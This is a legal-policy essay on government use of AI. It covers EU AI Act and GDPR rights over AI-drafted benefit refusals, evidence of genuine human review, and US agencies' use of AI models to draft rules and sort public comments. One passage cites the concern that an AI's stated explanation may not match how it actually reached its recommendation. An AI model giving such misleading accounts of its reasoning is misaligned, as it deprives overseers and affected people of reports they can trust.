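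Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), applies when an authority takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the article can cover a letter that an official has carefully checked, and it would let the woman find out that a model had drafted hers.

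It is not entirely clear when the right under Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. The European Union originally set the date at 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation did not postpone Article 86. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

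An authority has a strong argument that the right in Article 86 does not apply yet, because it depends on there being a high-risk system and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The grace period for older systems also covers the whole regulation, with no exception for Article 86. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published. The authority's argument seems better, so in 2026 a claimant should not rely on Article 86 alone. She can also use the GDPR's right to an explanation if the official's review was a sham, or the national duty to give reasons if it was not.

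### Forty seconds or fifty minutes

Suppose the woman's benefit comes up for renewal. A model processes her 60-page file and drafts a 1,200-word refusal, which states that she can sit for six hours a day and can therefore do office work.

A hurried official signs the draft 40 seconds after opening it. Just reading the letter would have taken her almost five minutes at 250 words a minute. A careful official spends 50 minutes on the file for the same draft and finds that the doctor recorded severe pain after four hours of sitting. She rewrites the paragraph, considers whether there are jobs that would let the woman stand for part of the day, concludes that there are, and signs the refusal.

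In the United States, the woman would first appeal within the agency, where a judge would consider her case afresh. If a court ever reviewed the hurried official's letter, it could reject the finding about six hours because the doctor's report contradicts it, not because she signed it quickly. If the report had supported six hours, the court would probably have presumed that the official did her job and upheld the same 40-second decision. The court's ruling on the careful official's letter would depend on whether the evidence supported her finding about other jobs.

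Under M-25-21, the agency would have to presume that its tool was high-impact, because the tool helps decide whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. On OPM's reasoning, work like the careful official's could rebut that presumption, but work like the hurried official's could not. Because the agency classifies the tool and not each letter, it would have to determine which official was typical.

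In Leipzig, the hurried official's refusal would be a solely automated decision based on health data and would face the same legal hurdles as design A. The careful official's refusal would probably fall outside Article 22. The draft may have influenced her, since she saw its conclusion before she opened the file, but she tested it against the evidence, corrected it and reached a conclusion for her own reasons. Once the AI Act's rules apply, the tool would be high-risk whichever official used it.

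### Proving which happened

The two letters look almost alike, so the woman would need evidence from the agency's computers. The most useful evidence is a log of which documents the official opened and when. It should include the days before the signature, because an official who studied the file on Tuesday can honestly sign in 40 seconds on Wednesday. A long viewing time doesn't prove review either, since a draft may stay open for 50 minutes while the official is at lunch.

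The agency should also keep the model's unedited draft for comparison with the signed letter. A corrected comma proves only that the official had the text open. The careful official's edit is much stronger evidence of review, because she added the four-hour limit, which was in the doctor's report but not in the draft. She could hardly have done so without reading the report or talking to someone who had. If an official agrees with the entire draft, a short note citing the pages that persuaded her could serve the same purpose, though it would prove little if the model wrote the note too.

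An error left in the signed letter is evidence of carelessness, but how strong that evidence is depends on the error. A careful official can miss a wrong date, while half a page about an invented hospital visit suggests that nobody compared the draft with the file. The number of refusals the official signed that day can also help show whether they reviewed each one carefully.

An agency can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into some drafts and stopping those drafts before they go out. If officials catch 9 out of 10 errors, the agency has good evidence that they normally read what they sign. It would still need the review log to establish what happened in a particular case.

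Europeans have a better chance of getting such evidence. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can find out when and why an organization's staff consulted their personal data, but usually not which employees did. The woman in Leipzig could therefore ask whether anyone had opened her medical report before the agency refused her. The US Privacy Act requires agencies to log many disclosures of a person's records, but not access by employees who need the records for their work.

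American agencies also usually keep internal drafts out of the administrative record, reasoning that staff will not advise candidly if outsiders can read their advice. That reason does not apply to a model's draft, because the prospect of disclosure does not inhibit software. It applies better to the official's comments and edits, which reveal what she was thinking. A court could order the agency to produce the model's draft but let it withhold the official's comments. The woman whose case was decided would then lose the best evidence of whether anyone had thought about it.

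If the agency kept neither a log nor a copy of the AI's draft, the missing records would count against it in Europe, as they did against Uber in Amsterdam, but usually not in an American court.

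## May an agency use AI to write rules and answer public comments?

The APA does not expressly forbid a federal agency from using AI to write a rule. But when an agency makes or repeals a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice. Lawyers disagree about how much of that work a person must do.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals, so even in Europe it does not settle whether an agency may use AI to write rules and answer comments. Suppose a benefit agency adopts a rule that anyone who can sit for six hours a day is able to work. The rule applies to everyone, and an AI could draft it without processing any claimant's data. Article 22 would matter only later, if a program applied the rule to a particular claimant and stopped her benefit. If she had commented on the proposal, software that sorted the comments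 would process her personal data, so other parts of the GDPR would apply. But Article 22 requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and sorting a comment will seldom have one. In the United States, the limits on AI in rulemaking come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

### Plans and practice

In July 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting body that had used ChatGPT on the humanities grants, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite DOGE's claim that this would save "93% of Man Hours". The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At an ordinary reading speed, a reviewer could read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, with no time left to check them. The figure for comments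 makes sense only as an average, with staff reading one in every 6,000 if a comment takes a minute to read.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out that DOGE's slides also said agencies' "policy and legal teams" should make all the decisions. The tool, SweetREX, was created by an economics undergraduate and ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. In practice, staff may have had less freedom than the slides suggest. According to Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, DOGE used the tool to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and staff had to justify any disagreement with it in writing. A housing department spokesperson told reporters that the aim was not to replace staff's judgment (quoted in The Lowdown Blog, 2025).

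By February 2026, DOGE had disbanded and the expected wave of repeals had not reached the White House's regulatory review office. By then the Transportation Department had a similar plan. ProPublica reported in January that the department wanted Gemini to do "80% to 90%" of the work of writing regulations, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* repeated the figure. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He told staff, "We want good enough", according to Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* (2026). Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules, PYMNTS reported.

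Agencies have also adopted more modest tools for handling comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has announced that AI will help sort its comments under human supervision, but the National Law Review describes the agency's overall adoption of AI as "much more aspirational than real".

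Outsiders often can't tell whether AI helped to produce a particular rule. Dooling and Ascher write in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in one final rule that it had used AI but would not disclose how. Student Defense (2025), a legal advocacy group, sued the Education Department after it failed to answer a request for records about its alleged use of AI to review comments. Democracy Forward sued for records of the housing department's AI-proposed repeals. Because these lawsuits seek records rather than challenge a rule, they are unlikely to decide whether the APA allows an agency to rely on AI.

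### How far the precedents go

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argued in early 2026 that the APA requires substantive human involvement in rulemaking. They were writing in a symposium on AI and the APA in *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. They were addressing an extreme case in which AI chooses the rule, writes the justification and rebuts the comments, and officials rubber-stamp the result. They rely on older cases about staff work and computer models.

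The APA lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". An agency head does not have to read every comment. But in *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984), a dispute between shippers and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the D.C. Circuit warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency could breach the same duty by relying on an AI's skewed summary.

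The inference is sound, but the court's warning concerns only the accuracy of a summary, and an accurate summary by software would seem to satisfy it as well as one by an employee. The court also said only that such reliance "may" be a breach, and Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the limits of the rule are far from clear. A challenger would have to show that the summary left out or distorted something important, which is difficult without seeing the summary.

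Agencies must also explain and defend the models they use. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about lead in gasoline, the D.C. Circuit required the EPA to explain a model's assumptions and methods and, if challenged, to defend them fully. *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007) is more useful to challengers because the agency lost. It had relied partly on a crash-risk model to let truckers drive for longer. The D.C. Circuit struck down the parts of the rule that allowed this because the agency had not disclosed the model's method in time for comment and had not explained important elements of it.

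Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. This follows easily if the model produces evidence for the rule, such as an estimate of how many claimants can sit for six hours, but it does not follow if the model only shortens the agency's sentences, because the agency then relies on nothing the model found. Software that sorts comments is harder to classify because its output is not evidence for the rule but affects which evidence officials see. An agency should at least have to explain how it checked that the software did not keep important objections from reaching officials.

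In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit said that final responsibility for policy lies with "the agency rather than the computer". The EPA had used a computer model to forecast the effects of emission limits for new coal-fired power plants, and the court upheld the limits. It described the agency's responsibility as one of several safeguards that made such models acceptable, along with disclosing their assumptions and admitting uncertainty. The case therefore supports the view that someone at the agency must make the policy choice, but it does not establish how long that person must spend on it or who may draft the explanation.

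Ascher and Lewis also argue that an official who rubber-stamps an AI's proposal risks giving a "contrived" reason for it. The word comes from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the reason was a pretext. That precedent would help a challenger who could prove that officials had decided on a repeal for one reason and then asked an AI to invent another. It is less helpful against an official who spends 12 minutes on the draft and sincerely agrees with it, because she is not hiding her real reason, even if her review is inadequate.

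The last argument from Ascher and Lewis is their weakest. Under *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), a court can disqualify an official from a rulemaking if there is clear and convincing evidence that she has an "unalterably closed mind" on a critical issue. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met this standard, but they suggest that a prompt can close an AI's mind completely. A court would probably answer that the AI is not the official making the decision, though the prompt could still be useful evidence about the person who wrote it. In another symposium post, *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines an agency telling an AI to "rebut and reject all critical comments". That instruction would suggest that the agency did not intend to consider them.

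### The case for letting agencies use AI

In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not require more rulemaking procedure than Congress has required. The APA requires agencies to consider comments but does not specify how to divide the work. Agencies have long paid contractors to read and summarize comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, law professor Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories.

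Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, argue that a court is unlikely to look into how an agency used AI to draft a rule if the published rule weighs the evidence, considers alternatives and answers the significant comments, unless something else makes the court suspicious. If the rule fails to do these things, the court will strike it down whether or not AI was involved. They still advise caution. An agency that asks an AI for three possible standards, with the pros and cons of each, and then chooses among them is in a stronger legal position than one that adopts the single standard an AI proposed.

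AI could also give comments more attention than they receive now. A 2020 rule on environmental reviews drew over 1.1 million comments, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. An employee who spent one minute reading each would need about nine years of full-time work. Many comments in mass comment campaigns are copies of the same letter, and a tired reader can easily miss the few that differ. Software can process every comment and group the copies, leaving staff more time for the unusual ones.

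Some advocates consider AI most useful for finding rules that need attention. *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, another *Notice & Comment* post, by McLaughlin and Scacchi, describes a database that links every part of the federal regulations to the statute that authorizes it. No person could hold all that material in mind, and an agency lawyer can check any link by reading the statute. Reeve Bull's symposium post recommends that federal agencies learn from Virginia, which has used AI to streamline its regulations.

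Even James Burnham, DOGE's former general counsel, did not defend rubber-stamping. Ascher and Lewis quote his view, from the same blog, that lawyers and policy experts would still have "substantial work" to do after an agency had used every available AI tool. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the law requires people to do specific parts of the work than about whether people must take part.

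### Is writing part of the decision?

Bridget Dooling, a law professor who helped organize the symposium, believes an AI-drafted justification for a rule cannot be lawful, because reasoning is part of what Congress told the agency to do. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* records her objection that having a "human in the loop" is too thin an account of what agencies owe the public. She still sees good uses for AI that helps officials without replacing their analysis.

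Aida explains that writing might matter because people often discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something. An official who has to defend a proposal against a good objection may change her mind, and an employee told to rebut a comment may develop doubts while writing. Having an AI draft the reply removes that opportunity, even if someone reads the draft afterward.

This is a good reason for officials to write the important parts themselves, but a weak basis for a legal prohibition. Courts already accept reasons that staff drafted for the officials who adopted them, and an agency head may sign a rule without having written any of it. Aida acknowledges that agencies may already be so attached to their proposals that comments seldom change them. Jones and Ünel go further, describing agencies as essentially finishing many rules before the public sees them. If so, AI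 would replace less deliberation than Dooling fears, though it could also remove what little remains.

A hundred-page explanation that staff wrote is still different from one that nobody at the agency thought through. Courts cannot read officials' minds, so they examine the agency's procedures and published reasons. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem argues that this approach works better for people than for software. Agency employees swear an oath, and the law protects them if they report misconduct. These safeguards don't address the risk that an AI's explanation of a recommendation may not match how it reached it.

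Coglianese, who has long argued that agencies may automate many decisions, takes a position between these two, because he thinks the use of AI matters legally mainly when it makes the agency's work worse. But he warns that a chatbot will answer a policy question confidently whether or not it can answer correctly, and that an agency has to forecast the effects of its rule. For the six-hour rule, the agency would need evidence about how many people with spinal injuries could hold a job. A well-written paragraph asserting that they could would not be enough, whether a person or a model wrote it. Coglianese's test fits the existing cases better than Dooling's, and it will remain useful as models improve, because an agency whose model makes good forecasts can prove that it does.

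### Finding the comment that matters

An agency must respond to significant comments, and a comment's significance does not depend on how many people agree with it. Suppose 100,000 people comment on the six-hour rule, including ten spine specialists who point out that a patient may sit for six hours one day and be unable to sit at all the next. A tool like the CDC's, which labels comments as supportive, opposed or neutral, would group the specialists with everyone else who opposes the proposal. If the agency then overlooked their point, a court applying *State Farm* could find that it had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

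Checking a random sample would probably not reveal the mistake. If staff read 1,000 of the comments, they would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. The software could also handle 99.99 percent of the comments correctly and still miss all ten.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) suggests two better tests. An agency could run the tool on comments from an earlier rulemaking and compare its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. It could also pick out comments that staff independently consider significant, such as those from medical associations, and check whether the tool's summary includes them. But the old summary may have missed things too, and staff will tend to choose comments from organizations they know, so the tool could miss a comment from an unknown specialist without either test revealing it.

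Ascher proposes a general principle that agencies should not use AI for a task if checking the result would take as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check whether an AI has described one court case correctly, but would struggle to check its conclusion that a rule is consistent with every relevant case. Ascher is unsure whether comment summaries are easy enough to check. That may depend on how staff use the tool. If staff use it only to group comments by subject and still read each group's distinct arguments, they can correct its mistakes as they work. If staff rely on it instead of reading the comments, they may not find out what it missed until someone sues.

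Commenters also use AI. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Such campaigns give agencies more reason to sort comments with software and to avoid treating the number on each side as a measure of public opinion.

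### What must the agency keep?

In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued guidance on when agencies should preserve AI materials. Under the guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record, and there is no "one size fits all" approach (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its decisions and activities. A request to correct a comma is probably not covered, but the instructions that determined how software sorted 100,000 comments probably are, because without them nobody could later reconstruct what the agency had considered.

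A court may not see a prompt even if the agency keeps it. The judge in the humanities grants case found the administrative record incomplete without the files of the staff who had used ChatGPT. But the deliberative process privilege usually lets agencies withhold documents that staff wrote while helping to make a decision. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that such documents are not part of the administrative record, and that an agency need not list them unless there is evidence of bad faith or improper behavior.

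The privilege can cover summaries. In *Montrose Chemical Corporation v. Train* (1974), EPA staff had summarized a hearing record of more than 9,000 pages for the agency's head, who was deciding what to do about the pesticide DDT. The D.C. Circuit let the EPA keep the summaries secret because the evidence was already public and the staff's selection from it would have revealed how they and the agency's head weighed the issues. An agency could make the same argument about an AI's summary of public comments.

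The argument for protection is weaker for the AI's output than for the prompt, because disclosing a machine's draft inhibits nobody. A prompt that lists the objections the software should look for may reveal a great deal about officials' thinking. But the prompt is also where a challenger would find evidence that the agency had set out to dismiss its critics. If courts protect both, the warning in *National Small Shipments* will be almost impossible to enforce against AI, because no challenger could show that a secret summary was skewed. A judge could reduce the problem by examining the material privately.

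### What must the agency disclose?

Members of the public can also ask about an agency's use of AI before it adopts a rule. In 2025, when the government's personnel office proposed a rule on the civil service, Governing for Impact submitted a comment asking whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product it had used, what the prompts and outputs were, and what checks staff had made. Ascher describes the comment in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. He acknowledges that the APA may not require an agency to disclose every use of AI, but argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure.

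The duty to disclose technical material during the comment period comes largely from *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit faulted the EPA for not revealing the test data and methods behind its emission limits for cement plants. The APA does not expressly mention this duty, and Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 2008 that the doctrine was inconsistent with the statute's text. Adam Crews warned in the symposium that someone who relies on *Portland Cement* to learn about an agency's AI might instead give courts a chance to overrule it. He would prefer that agencies develop good customs first and courts then build on them, although bad customs could take hold in the meantime.

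An agency could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the AI's summary of the comments alongside its own response and inviting corrections before it adopts the rule. The ten spine specialists could then check whether the summary included their objection.
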